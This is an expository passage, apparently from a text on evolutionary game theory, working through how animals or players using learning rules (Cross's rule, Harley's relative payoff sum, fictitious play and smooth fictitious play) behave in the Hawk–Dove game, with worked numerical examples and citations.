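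The rule still moves p in the right direction on average. The animal plays Hawk with probability p, and p then rises by θ(1 − p) times Hawk's rescaled payoff. It plays Dove with probability 1 − p, and p then falls by θp times Dove's rescaled payoff. Both terms contain p(1 − p), so the expected motion is:

expected change in p = θp(1 − p) × (expected u from Hawk − expected u from Dove) = θp(1 − p) × (payoff gap)/7

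This is the replicator step with θ/7 as its step size. Adding 3 to every payoff does not alter the expected change in p, because the constant cancels when one payoff is subtracted from the other. The animal never has to estimate the difference between the payoffs, because it plays Hawk and Dove at different times and the difference between their effects on p serves as the comparison.

Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls (2012), in *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared this expected change in p with those of five other learning rules and found that all six contain the payoff gap. Gradient ascent, for example, changes p by θ times the gap, without the factor p(1 − p), but it requires the learner to know the gap. Cross's rule includes the factor because an animal learns about an action only when it takes that action.

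The change in any single round is mostly due to chance. If the opponent also plays Hawk half the time, the four outcomes in the table are equally likely and average 0.498, a fall of 0.0018. The standard deviation of the change is 0.033, about 18 times the average fall.

The table also averages over who wins a fight. If an animal instead responds to its own wins and losses, its payoff from a fight is either 4 or −10, so the scaling has to be u = (payoff + 10)/14. A lost fight then leaves p unchanged, and a win raises p as much as an uncontested resource does. On average, p moves in the same direction but half as fast, because the divisor is 14 instead of 7.

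### What Börgers and Sarin proved

If each step is small, an animal plays many rounds before p moves far, and good and bad luck largely cancel. Börgers and Sarin made this precise in 1997. In their result, the learners play T/θ rounds for a fixed length of time T, so smaller steps come with more rounds. As θ approaches zero, so does the probability that the learners' behaviour is further than any chosen distance from the replicator solution at time T. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates the theorem and makes explicit its main restriction, which is that the convergence holds over any fixed, finite length of time.

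A rough calculation shows why. Over T/θ rounds, expected changes of order θ add up to a total of order T. Chance deviations are also of order θ per round, but they partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds and is of order √(Tθ). Cutting θ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore makes the total chance deviation ten times smaller at the same T. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners at θ = 0.001 in three standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and the learners' paths closely followed the replicator curves.

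The theorem fixes T first and then lets θ shrink. An animal has a fixed θ and keeps playing, so the theorem does not cover where its p will be after an unlimited number of rounds. It also does not guarantee that p will approach the mixed equilibrium. When two animals only ever meet each other, that equilibrium is a saddle, and the replicator solution leads away from it.

The theorem also requires that payoffs only encourage the action taken. Börgers and Sarin covered other cases in a working-paper version, where the limit combines the replicator process with a second effect, "probability matching". In psychology, probability matching means that an animal divides its choices in proportion to how often each one succeeds, although it would do better to choose the more successful one every time.

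### Lock-in by chance

Suppose every opponent plays Dove, so that Hawk earns 4 and Dove earns 2. An animal starts at p = 0.1 with θ = 0.1. Each time it plays Dove, it receives u = 5/7, and p falls to 0.929 of its previous value. After playing Dove many times in a row, the animal has almost no chance of trying Hawk and discovering the better payoff.

The probability that the run never ends is the product of the probabilities of playing Dove in every future round:

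(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.929) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.929²) × …

Because p falls geometrically, the chances of playing Hawk along such a run add up to only 1.4, and the animal has about a 24% chance of never playing Hawk again, even though Hawk would double its payoff. With θ = 0.01 that chance is less than one in a million, because p falls so slowly that the animal is almost certain to play Hawk several times before p becomes small.

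*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner's probability stops changing once it reaches 0 or 1. With a step size below 1, the probability cannot reach either value exactly from anywhere in between, but this hardly matters in practice, since an animal whose probability of Hawk is one in a billion will almost never play it. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, point out that a simulation of a closely related rule can end at exactly 1 only through an error such as rounding.

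In a large population, lock-in happens even when Hawk and Dove have equal expected payoffs. When the population average is at the equilibrium of 0.4, each animal's expected change in p is zero, but p still drifts until it is close to 0 or 1, as it did for most learners in Bouteiller and colleagues' simulation. Because the expected change is zero, an animal that starts at 0.4 has a 40% chance of becoming a permanent Hawk. The population average therefore stays at 0.4 while individuals stop mixing Hawk and Dove.

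If steps are small, this takes much longer than the approach to equilibrium. The table measures mixing by the average of p(1 − p), which is zero when every animal always plays the same action. The middle column assumes all animals have the same p.

| θ | Rounds for the average's distance from 0.4 to halve | Rounds for mixing to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 120 to 180 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 12,000 to 18,000 |
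| 0.001 | 4,000 | 1.2 to 1.8 million |

The time the population takes to reach equilibrium is proportional to 1/θ, where θ is the step size, and the time animals take to lock in to one strategy is proportional to 1/θ². Börgers and Sarin's theorem describes the approach to equilibrium. When θ is large, animals begin to lock in soon after the population reaches equilibrium.

Lock-in doesn't lower payoffs while the average stays at V/C, but it leaves the population unable to respond to change. If C rises from 10 to 20, the equilibrium falls from 0.4 to 0.2. At the old average, Hawks now earn −0.8 and Doves 1.2, but the locked-in Hawks never play Dove, so they never learn that it earns more.

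One remedy is to keep every animal trying both actions. Bauer and colleagues add θM(c − p) to each Cross update, which pulls p towards a fixed value c. With M = 0.01 and c = 0.5 in a large population, the average settles at about 0.406, close to the true equilibrium of 0.4, and differences between animals no longer last. Chance still creates new differences, and the variance of p is roughly proportional to θ/M. At θ = 0.001 the standard deviation is about 0.08, but at θ = 0.1 chance outweighs the pull and most animals spend most of their time near 0 or 1. A stronger pull keeps the animals more alike but moves the average further from 0.4. Bauer and colleagues likewise say that a weaker pull gives a more accurate result but takes longer to reach it.

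Another remedy is to reduce the step size over time. If the step in round n is 1/n, p falls only in proportion to 1/n^(5/7) during an unbroken run of Dove in the example above. The chances of playing Hawk in future rounds then add up to infinity, so the animal is certain to try Hawk again. The total effect of chance also becomes finite, and an animal in a population at equilibrium can settle on a mixed strategy. The drawback is that an experienced animal responds slowly when conditions change.

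### Aspiration levels and repeated Chicken

Cross's rule treats every payoff above the minimum as a reward. An aspiration level, A, makes it possible for an outcome to disappoint. Payoffs above A encourage the action taken, and payoffs below A discourage it. Macy and Flache used such a rule in 2002 to study repeated games, and Izquierdo and colleagues replicated their model. It first converts the payoff into a stimulus between −1 and 1:

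s = (payoff − A)/(largest distance between A and any possible payoff)

If s is positive, the probability of the action taken rises by θs times its distance from 1. If s is negative, that probability falls by θ|s| times its current value.

With A = 1, a fight between two Hawks has a stimulus of −1. For an animal with p = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, p drops to 0.45, whereas Cross's rule left it at 0.5. From the same starting values, taking the resource from a Dove raises p to 0.538. A Dove that meets a Hawk gets 0, which is below A, so its p rises to 0.513. When two Doves meet, each gets 2, which is above A, so p falls to 0.488.

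The costly fight now has the effect one would expect, but the rule no longer follows the replicator equation. If everyone in a large population has the same probability x of playing Hawk, and A lies between 0 and V/2, the expected changes cancel when:

x/(1 − x) = √[(V/2 + A)/((C − V)/2 + A)]

At the mixed equilibrium, the odds of playing Hawk are V/(C − V), or 2 to 3 in the running example. The aspiration rule adds A to the numerator and denominator, then takes the square root. Both steps move the odds towards 1. With A = 1, the population settles at a Hawk probability of 0.464 instead of 0.4. An individual facing opponents who always play Hawk with probability 0.7 would settle at about 0.38, although always playing Dove would give it the highest payoff. This is because each time it plays Dove and meets a Hawk, its payoff falls short of its aspiration, which raises its probability of playing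 Hawk.

In repeated Chicken, "cooperate" means Dove and "defect" means Hawk. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007), in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games*, analysed how a fixed pair of players behaves under this rule in any two-player, two-action game. They distinguished two kinds of state that attract the players. In a self-reinforcing equilibrium, each player always takes the same action and is satisfied, so neither changes. In a self-correcting equilibrium, the expected motion leads back to the equilibrium after a small disturbance.

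Their main result, as their 2008 paper summarises it, is that most such pairs eventually approach a self-reinforcing equilibrium if one exists. Otherwise, behaviour keeps fluctuating, and its long-run distribution does not depend on where the pair began. To find the possible end states for the running example, one only has to check which outcomes give both animals more than A:

| Aspiration | Where a large population settles | Outcomes a fixed pair can lock into |
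|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.40 | Any, including two Hawks |
| −1 | 0.44 | One Hawk and one Dove, or two Doves |
| 1 | 0.46 | Two Doves only |
| 3 | 0.48 | None |

Animals with an aspiration of −4 are satisfied by any outcome, so a pair can end up fighting forever, earning an average of −3 each. With an aspiration of 1, the pair is certain to end up playing Dove forever, earning 2 each. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either animal could earn 4 by switching to Hawk, but both are satisfied, so neither tries anything else.

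The expected motion does not predict this ending. For a pair with A = 1, it leads to the self-correcting equilibrium, where both play Hawk with probability 0.464, and even near permanent peace it leads away from peace. In that region, most rounds are between two Doves and make both animals slightly less likely to play Hawk. Occasionally one plays Hawk, and both animals' probabilities of playing Hawk rise by a much larger amount. These rare jumps outweigh the small steps on average, but a long enough run without a jump makes peace permanent. For two animals at p = 0.1, the chance that such a run starts immediately is 19% with θ = 0.5 but only about one in 3,700 with θ = 0.1.

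Learners can therefore take an extremely long time to reach a self-reinforcing equilibrium. Izquierdo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per case of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation was the only such equilibrium. With a learning rate of θ = 0.5, nearly all pairs were almost always cooperating after 512 rounds. With θ = 1/16, pairs were still clustered near the self-correcting equilibrium after more than two million rounds. For animals that learn in small steps and meet at most a few thousand times, the self-correcting equilibrium is the better prediction.

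A single mistake can also end peace. When Izquierdo and colleagues made players occasionally take the wrong action, the players no longer settled permanently on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the running example with A = 1 and θ = 0.1, suppose one of two peaceful animals plays Hawk by mistake. Its own p jumps to about 0.075 and its opponent's to about 0.025, while each later round between two Doves lowers these values by only 2.5%. Even without further mistakes, the chance that neither ever plays Hawk again is less than 2%.

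These results depend on each pair of actions always giving the same payoffs. If two displaying animals cannot share the resource, one gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If A is above 0, the loser is then disappointed, so the pair cannot lock into a peaceful state.

### Harley's relative payoff sum and the Roth–Erev rule

The biologist Calvin Harley proposed a rule in 1981 that stores running totals instead of a probability. The animal keeps a sum for each action, S_H for Hawk and S_D for Dove, and after every round it updates both:

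new S_H = (1 − μ)S_H + μr_H + payoff, if it played Hawk

new S_D = (1 − μ)S_D + μr_D

Each round's payoff is added to S_H if the animal played Hawk and to S_D if it played Dove. The probability of playing Hawk in the next round is Hawk's share of the total, S_H/(S_H + S_D). The memory parameter μ is the fraction of each sum that the animal forgets per round, so a value of zero means perfect memory. The residuals r_H and r_D are the levels to which the sums return without any payoffs, and they can represent inherited preferences. Payoffs must not be negative, so 3 has to be added to each payoff in the running example.

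With perfect memory, this is Cross's rule with a shrinking step size. If S is the sum of the two totals, a payoff for Hawk raises p by payoff/(S + payoff) times (1 − p), and a payoff for Dove lowers p by the same fraction of p. If each total starts at 35, the four outcomes in the first table give p values of 0.545, 0.500, 0.479 and 0.467, close to the Cross results. After 100 rounds at equilibrium, S has grown from 70 to about 490, and the same payoffs move p about one seventh as far.

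In 1995 the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev introduced a very similar rule to explain how people learn in laboratory games. In their basic version, past payoffs keep their full weight. A later version adds gradual forgetting and an experimentation term, which credits a small part of each payoff to the action not taken. With 5% of each payoff credited this way, a large population in the running example settles at a Hawk probability of about 0.427, because the credit moves each player's probability towards 0.5.

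Harley argued that natural selection should favour learning rules that take a population to the ESS, and that his rule is close to being one. Hines and Bishop disputed the argument in 1983, and Houston and Sumida returned to the question in a 1987 paper on matching and frequency dependence.

Harley's claim has some support. Without residuals, p stops changing on average when Hawk's share of the accumulated payoffs equals its share of the choices. This is the matching law, which psychologists have observed in many animal experiments. An animal that uses both actions satisfies it only when the two have the same average payoff, which in Hawk–Dove requires opponents to play Hawk with probability V/C. But the law then holds for any value of the animal's own p, so matching cannot bring each individual to the ESS. An animal that plays only Dove also satisfies it, no matter how high Hawk's payoff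 would be.

Perepelitsa (2019), in *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations*, worked out what happens when many such learners meet at random. With perfect memory, the average probability of Hawk, x, follows an equation that for the running example becomes:

dx/dt = 5(0.4 − x) × average of p(1 − p)/S

The average probability always moves towards 0.4 and eventually reaches it, but individuals generally keep different probabilities. Harley's claim is therefore true of the population as a whole but not of each animal. Perepelitsa's equation leaves out chance, which is a good approximation when payoffs are small compared with the sums. With S = 70, chance would also move an animal that starts at 0.4 by roughly 0.14 before its steps become too small to matter.

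Convergence is also very slow, because S keeps growing. Near the equilibrium, S rises by 4.2 per round, and the distance from 0.4 halves each time S grows about elevenfold. Starting from S = 70, the first halving takes about 170 rounds, the second 1,900 and the third 22,000. A larger constant added to payoffs slows convergence further, although the constant did not affect the direction of Cross's rule. If a lost fight counts as −10, the animal has to add 10 instead of 3, and each halving then requires S to grow about 650-fold.

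Forgetting keeps S bounded, so the animal continues to learn at a steady speed. Perepelitsa showed that when forgetting is combined with positive residuals, all individuals approach the same mixed strategy. That strategy is usually not the ESS. Let R be the sum of the two residuals and ρ Hawk's share of it. Ignoring chance, the population comes to rest where:

x(1 − x) × payoff gap = μR(x − ρ)

The left side pulls the probability of playing Hawk towards 0.4, and the right side pulls it towards the inherited preference ρ. If animals forget 10% per round and both residuals are 1, the population settles at 0.414. With residuals of 5, it settles at 0.445. It settles at exactly 0.4 only if ρ has already evolved to be 0.4.

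Residuals prevent lock-in. An animal that has played Dove for a long time in a population at equilibrium, with 10% forgetting and residuals of 1, has an S_D of about 43 and an S_H close to 1, so it still tries Hawk about once in 44 rounds. If the residuals are zero, S_H shrinks geometrically during a run of Dove, and permanent lock-in becomes possible, as under Cross's rule with a constant step.

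Perepelitsa concluded that selection should favour short memories and small residuals. The supporting simulations used 100 learners in a game where one action is always better, as Hawk is when V exceeds C. Learners forgot between 0.5% and 10% per game. The time until at least 90% of them chose the better action at least 90% of the time was inversely proportional to the rate of forgetting. These results are good evidence for such games but weaker evidence for contests with V below C, where learners have to sustain a mixture of Hawk and Dove. An animal that forgets half of its past each round has sums totalling about 8. The next update halves them to 4, so a payoff of 7 makes up more than 60% of the new total, and the animal's behaviour mostly reflects its latest contest.

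More information does not necessarily improve a rule of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games* (Funai, 2019) studied a version in which players also observe the foregone payoff, which is what the other action would have earned, and gave conditions under which each action's probability becomes proportional to its expected payoff. In the running example, a large population with probabilities proportional to expected payoffs would settle at 0.476, further from the ESS than under most of the rules that use only received payoffs. Under Harley's rule, an action's sum grows with both its payoff and how often the animal takes it, so the better action keeps becoming more likely until the payoffs are equal. When every round credits both actions, a small difference in payoffs produces only a small difference in probabilities, so the population stops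 well short of 0.4.

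## Updating from beliefs about what opponents will do

Under Cross's rule, an animal that meets only Doves may never discover that Hawk earns more, because it learns about an action only by taking it. But it has seen every opponent display, so it could work out what Hawk would have earned. Belief-based rules use this information. The animal estimates q, the probability that its next opponent will play Hawk, and uses it to compare what Hawk and Dove would earn on average. This section assumes that the animal is uncertain only about its opponent's action. Both contestants are equally likely to win a fight, and the section leaves out beliefs about strength.

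### Fictitious play

Brown proposed fictitious play, the oldest of these rules, in 1951 as a way to calculate equilibria. The play was "fictitious" because it took place in a player's head. Economists later adopted the rule as a model of learning from real contests.

The animal starts with some weight on Hawk and some on Dove, as if it had already seen a few opponents. After each contest, it adds 1 to the count for the action its opponent took. Its estimate is then:

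estimate of q = (starting Hawk weight + Hawks seen)/(total starting weight + contests seen)

The animal plays Hawk if its estimate of the probability that its opponent will play Hawk is below V/C, and Dove if the estimate is above V/C. If the estimate equals V/C, both actions have the same expected payoff and the animal may take either.

Suppose the starting weights are 0.5 on Hawk and 0.5 on Dove, and V/C is 0.4. The first estimate is 0.5, which is above V/C, so the animal plays Dove. If its first four opponents play Dove, Dove, Hawk and Hawk, the estimate moves to 0.25, 0.167, 0.375 and 0.5. The animal therefore plays Hawk in rounds two to four and returns to Dove in round five. Its own payoffs don't affect the estimate, so it would have returned to Dove even if it had won in round four.

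*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) points out that a player needs to observe its opponents' actions and know its own payoffs to use the rule. In Hawk–Dove, an animal can see in every contest whether its opponent attacked, and the only payoff information it needs is the ratio V/C. An animal using the rule will eventually find the best reply to any opponent whose probability of playing Hawk stays fixed.

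Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, explain when it makes sense to predict a rival's play by counting its past moves. A Bayesian would do this if they believed that the rival plays Hawk with the same unknown probability in every round, and the starting weights would represent their prior belief. That belief is false if the rival is also learning. Fudenberg and Kreps ask why a player who is learning should assume that its rivals are not.

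### Rivals in step

Now let two animals that only ever meet each other both use fictitious play, with the same starting weights of 0.5 and 0.5:

| Round | Each animal's estimate of q | Both play | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Dove | 2 |
| 2 | 0.250 | Hawk | −3 |
| 3 | 0.500 | Dove | 2 |
| 4 | 0.375 | Hawk | −3 |
| 5 | 0.500 | Dove | 2 |
| 6 | 0.417 | Dove | 2 |
| 7 | 0.357 | Hawk | −3 |

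Because the two animals hold the same beliefs, they make the same choice, observe the same result and update identically. From round six, the pattern of the first five rounds repeats forever. Each animal plays Hawk in two rounds out of five, so its Hawk frequency approaches the equilibrium value of 0.4, as does its rival's estimate of it. But because their choices always match, they fight in 40% of rounds, compared with 16% if they mixed independently at 0.4. Their average payoff is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0, compared with 1.2 under independent mixing.

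If both animals always choose the same action and play Hawk in a fraction x of rounds, each earns V/2 − xC/2 per round on average. For any V below C, this average is zero when x = V/C. Each animal still expects about 1.2 in every round, because it treats its rival's action as independent of its own.

Fudenberg and Kreps found this failure in the battle of the sexes, a game with the same structure. In their example, two players earn nothing round after round while their beliefs converge to the mixed equilibrium. Hopkins (1995), in *Learning, Matching and Aggregation*, gives a version that he also calls Hawk–Dove. His players keep a running total of what each action would have earned against the opponents they have met, and play the action with the higher total. This is equivalent to fictitious play, because the difference between the totals is the payoff gap at the observed Hawk frequency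 multiplied by the number of rounds.

Unequal beliefs can end the synchrony. Suppose the first animal's starting Hawk weight is 0.5 and the second's is 0.65, each out of a total of 1:

| Round | First animal's estimate | Second animal's estimate | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.650 | Dove, Dove | 2, 2 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.325 | Hawk, Hawk | −3, −3 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.550 | Dove, Dove | 2, 2 |
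| 4 | 0.375 | 0.413 | Hawk, Dove | 4, 0 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.530 | Hawk, Dove | 4, 0 |

In round four the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 0.4, so the first animal, which had expected a milder opponent than the second had, plays Hawk and the second plays Dove. What each sees the other play confirms its own choice, so neither changes again. Fudenberg and Kreps state the general result that players who reach a strict Nash equilibrium under fictitious play repeat it forever.

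A small difference in beliefs may not be enough to separate the two animals, however. With starting Hawk weights of 0.45 and 0.55, they make the same choice in every round. The gap between their estimates shrinks as observations accumulate, and so does the distance from the estimates to the threshold of 0.4, so the threshold never falls between them. In the running example, the starting weights from 0 to 1 divide into five bands of width 0.2. Two animals separate within four rounds if they start in different bands, and never separate if they start in the same one. If each animal's starting weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, one pair in five never separates.

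Random choice can help when an estimate lands exactly on V/C. If both animals start with a Hawk weight of 0.2, their estimates reach exactly 0.4 in round three and every five rounds after that. If each then chooses Hawk or Dove with equal probability, there is an even chance each time that one plays Hawk and the other Dove. Sela and Herreiner (1997) assume such random tie-breaking in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*. The first table contradicts their suggestion that players whose beliefs and payoffs are rational numbers will always escape miscoordination this way, because it contains only rational numbers and no tie ever occurs.

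Sela and Herreiner also prove that synchrony cannot last if the two players' mixed-equilibrium probabilities differ. Suppose both animals start as in the first table, but the second values the resource at 4.1, so its threshold is 0.41. They play the same action as each other for ten rounds, and in round eleven both hold an estimate of 0.409. The first animal then plays Dove and the second plays Hawk, and they keep those roles from then on. Lasting synchrony under fictitious play therefore requires exactly equal values of V/C, which the standard Hawk–Dove model assumes but real rivals will rarely have.

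### What the convergence theorem promises

Miyasawa proved in 1961 that fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game with two players and two actions each. The convergence is in how often each player has taken each action, and hence in the other player's belief. The proof relied on a particular way of breaking ties, as Moon (2026) explains in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, and *A 2×2 Game without the Fictitious Play Property* later gave an example that fails to converge without such a rule. Later proofs allow any tie-breaking rule if the game is nondegenerate, which with two actions means that a player who knows the opponent's action is never indifferent. Hawk–Dove with V below C satisfies this condition.

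The theorem doesn't determine which of the three equilibria a pair reaches. Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026) analyze a continuous-time version in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*. In games like Hawk–Dove, the mixed equilibrium is a saddle, as under the replicator step, so a pair splits into one Hawk and one Dove unless its beliefs start exactly on a dividing line. When both animals have the same V/C, the line is where their beliefs are equal.

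Liang and colleagues mainly study players who care about risk as well as average payoff. Under one standard measure of risk, such a player still switches from Hawk to Dove at a single estimate of q, but that threshold changes. If we apply their formula to the running example with a risk-aversion parameter of 0.1, counting a fight as its average payoff of −3, the threshold drops from 0.4 to about 0.30. Because the threshold is lower and convergence still holds, a cautious animal that starts with the same beliefs as a bolder rival will tend to end up as the Dove.

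The theorem also doesn't guarantee any particular payoff. Ostrovski and van Strien (2013) show in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* that players using the rule can earn more or less than at a Nash equilibrium. Both happen in Hawk–Dove, where the mixed equilibrium gives each animal an average of 1.2. Two animals in step average 0, and a pair that has split into one Hawk and one Dove averages 2 per animal.

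The animals also do not learn to mix. In the first table, each takes a definite action in every round, and only its record over time looks like a 40% mixture. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (Swenson, Kar and Xavier, 2015) distinguishes this weak convergence from a stronger kind, in which the probabilities that players use in each round also approach equilibrium, and adapts fictitious play to achieve it.

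Fictitious players are also short-sighted, since each maximises its payoff in the next round and ignores its effect on the rival's beliefs. Suppose one animal has played Dove for 100 rounds against a Hawk that started with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If the first animal now fights every time, the Hawk's estimate of the probability that its rival will fight passes 0.4 after 67 fights, and the Hawk switches to Dove. The first animal loses an average of 3 per fight, or 201 in total, whereas it would have earned 0 by yielding. It then gains 4 per round and recovers its losses after 51 more contests. Fudenberg and Kreps give a similar example of a player who steers a fictitious player's beliefs. They regard short-sighted choice as more plausible in a large population, where an animal rarely meets the same opponent again.

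### A population with different beliefs

Miscoordination can persist even in a large population. Hopkins points out that if all the members begin with the same beliefs, they all act alike, so every animal sees the same behaviour whoever it meets, and the whole population goes through the same cycle as an isolated pair.

If animals start with different beliefs, the population can be at the mixed equilibrium from the first round and stay there. Suppose 40% play Hawk at that equilibrium, so an animal plays Hawk when it estimates the share of Hawks to be below 0.4. Suppose also that the animals' starting estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each animal learns how the whole population behaved in every round. In the first round, the 40% with estimates below 0.4 play Hawk. Seeing this moves every estimate closer to 0.4 but none across it, so the same 40% play Hawk in every later round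 and the other 60% play Dove, even though their estimates become almost identical.

If all the animals update at once, the spread of starting weights has to be wide enough to prevent large swings. With starting weights between 0.3 and 0.7, the share of Hawks goes from 25% to 62.5%, then to 6% and 91%, because too many animals cross the threshold together. Hopkins avoids such swings by working in continuous time, arguing that a large population is unlikely to update in unison. In his model, the share of Hawks changes at a rate equal to the payoff gap times the density of animals at the point of switching. The share always moves towards V/C, and for one particular spread of beliefs it follows the replicator equation.

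### Smooth fictitious play

In fictitious play, an estimate of 0.399 makes an animal certain to play Hawk and one of 0.401 makes it certain to play Dove. Smooth fictitious play replaces this jump with a gradual response:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ × payoff gap))

The gap is the animal's expected payoff from Hawk minus its expected payoff from Dove, (C/2)(V/C − estimate of q), and λ is its sensitivity to payoffs. At λ = 0, the animal ignores payoffs and plays Hawk half the time. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary fictitious play.

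Fudenberg and Kreps justify this kind of randomness by supposing that each player's payoffs vary a little from round to round for reasons only that player can observe. For example, an animal gains more from food when it is hungry. The player has a definite preference in every round, but its choices look random to its rival. The formula above follows exactly if the variation in Hawk's payoff relative to Dove's has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution.

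At a symmetric rest point everyone plays Hawk with the same probability p, and everyone's estimate equals p. Taking log-odds in the running example gives:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 5λ(0.4 − p)

The solution is about 0.445 at λ = 1 and 0.462 at λ = 0.5. It cannot be 0.4, because Hawk and Dove earn the same there, and under the rule everyone would then play Hawk half the time. An animal plays Hawk less than half the time only if it expects Hawk to earn less than Dove, which requires opponents who play Hawk more than 40% of the time. The rest point therefore lies between V/C and 0.5. At the rest point for λ = 1, Hawk earns 0.22 less than Dove, and the mean payoff is 1.01, compared with 1.2 at V/C.

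*An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* shows that a single large population has only one such rest point in games like Hawk–Dove for every λ, and that this point approaches the Nash equilibrium as λ grows. The rest point is also stable, because when the population plays Hawk too often, its members raise their estimates of how often opponents play Hawk and then play it less themselves.

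For a fixed pair, stability depends on λ. Let a be the first animal's estimate of the second's Hawk probability, and b the second's estimate of the first's. Write L for the smooth response that turns an estimate into a probability of playing Hawk. The second animal plays Hawk with probability L(b), so on average a moves towards L(b), and b moves towards L(a) in the same way:

expected change in a = step × (L(b) − a)

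expected change in b = step × (L(a) − b)

Near the rest point, raising an estimate by a small amount lowers the animal's own Hawk probability by k times that amount, where k is the steepness of L:

k = λ(C/2)p(1 − p)

Suppose the first animal's estimate, a, is slightly above its rest-point value and the second's, b, is below it by the same amount, d. The second animal expects its opponent to play Hawk less often than at the rest point, so it plays Hawk more often itself, by kd. The first animal's estimate therefore moves towards a target that is too high by kd. The estimate falls back if k is below 1 but rises further if k is above 1, in which case the two animals' estimates move further apart. The mixed rest point is therefore stable for a pair only if k, which equals λ(C/2)p(1 − p), is below 1.

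| λ | Symmetric rest point | k | Where a fixed pair settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.62 | Both at 0.46 |
| 0.81 | 0.450 | 1.00 | Borderline |
| 1 | 0.445 | 1.23 | One at 0.80, the other at 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.414 | 6.1 | One near 1, the other near 0 |

At λ = 1, the more hawkish animal ends up earning about 2.9 per round and the other about 0.15.

Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) show in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* that this analysis still holds when payoffs vary randomly. For two-action games, they prove that play almost surely converges if there are only countably many rest points, and that it never converges to one that is unstable in the sense used here. If the two players' payoffs vary independently, their actions also become uncorrelated in the long run. Two animals with λ = 0.5 therefore fight in about 21% of rounds and have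 an average payoff of 0.93, while two exact fictitious players who always choose the same action as each other fight in 40% and have an average payoff of 0.

Stable mixing in a pair requires a lot of noise. An animal with λ = 0.5 still plays Hawk 18% of the time when it is certain that its opponent will fight. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) finds that if everyone is equally noisy, only implausibly high noise makes such mixing stable. Much less noise is enough if individuals differ, for example if 55% of each population is moderately noisy and the rest almost exact. In *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, Cianfanelli and Como (2023) prove for a wide class of games that strict equilibria, such as Hawk against Dove, are stable when noise is low, and that play always converges to a single rest point when noise is high enough.

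Higher stakes have the same effect as higher sensitivity, because λ multiplies the payoffs. Two animals with λ = 0.5 both keep mixing Hawk and Dove when V = 4 and C = 10. If V and C both double, they behave as they would with λ = 1 in the original contest, where one plays mostly Hawk and the other mostly Dove.

Adding a third animal makes mixing easier to sustain because, as under the replicator step, differences between members of a group of N have only 1/(N − 1) of the effect they have in a pair. The condition for mixing to persist becomes k < N − 1, so three animals with λ = 1 keep mixing, whereas two would split.

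### A replicator step that uses a belief

The replicator step from the first section needs q, and an animal can supply its own estimate:

new p = p + θp(1 − p) × (C/2)(V/C − estimate of q)

Suppose p = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, and the animal has seen 3 Hawks in 10 contests. The estimated payoff gap is 5(0.4 − 0.3) = 0.5, so p rises by 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0125, even if the animal has just lost a fight. Cross's rule, which needs no estimate of q, also follows the replicator step on average. Whether a rule is payoff-based therefore depends on what the animal uses in place of the payoff gap, not on whether the formula looks like the replicator equation.

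The belief can be as simple as "my next opponent will do what the last one did". The estimated gap is then 2 after a Dove and −3 after a Hawk. If θ is small, each step adds about θ times this gap to the log-odds of playing Hawk, so after n rounds an animal that started at p = 0.5 has:

p ≈ 1/(1 + exp(−θn × payoff gap at the observed Hawk frequency))

This is smooth fictitious play with λ = θn. With θ = 0.1, the animal's sensitivity λ is 1 after ten rounds and 10 after a hundred, so its choices become more decisive with experience. *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) describes the exact version in continuous time, where players who apply the smooth formula to each action's accumulated payoff follow the replicator equation.

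A longer memory adds a delay. Suppose θ is 0.1 and the estimate of q also moves one tenth of the way towards the opponent's current Hawk probability in each round. In a large population close to equilibrium, the average probability of playing Hawk then overshoots 0.4 by more than a third of its original distance before settling. In a fixed pair, the delay slows the split but does not prevent it. A small difference doubles about every ten rounds, compared with every six when both animals know the true gap.

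### Forgetting old observations

Fictitious play gives the first contest as much weight as the latest. That is sensible if the opponent never changes, but a learning opponent's early behaviour may say little about what it will do now. The update has a simple form:

new estimate = estimate + step × (observation − estimate)

The observation is 1 for Hawk and 0 for Dove. With a total starting weight of 1, the step in fictitious play is 1/2 after the first contest, 1/3 after the second, and so on. A constant step instead gives older observations less weight. With a step of 0.1, a contest's weight halves about every 6.6 rounds. A step of 1 gives a belief based only on the last contest, which economists associate with the nineteenth-century economist Cournot.

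An animal that updates its beliefs with a constant step notices change much faster. The Hawk that needed 67 fights to recognise its rival's rebellion would need five with a step of 0.1. The animal is also easier to manipulate, because the rebel now loses only 15 on average and recovers that in four contests.

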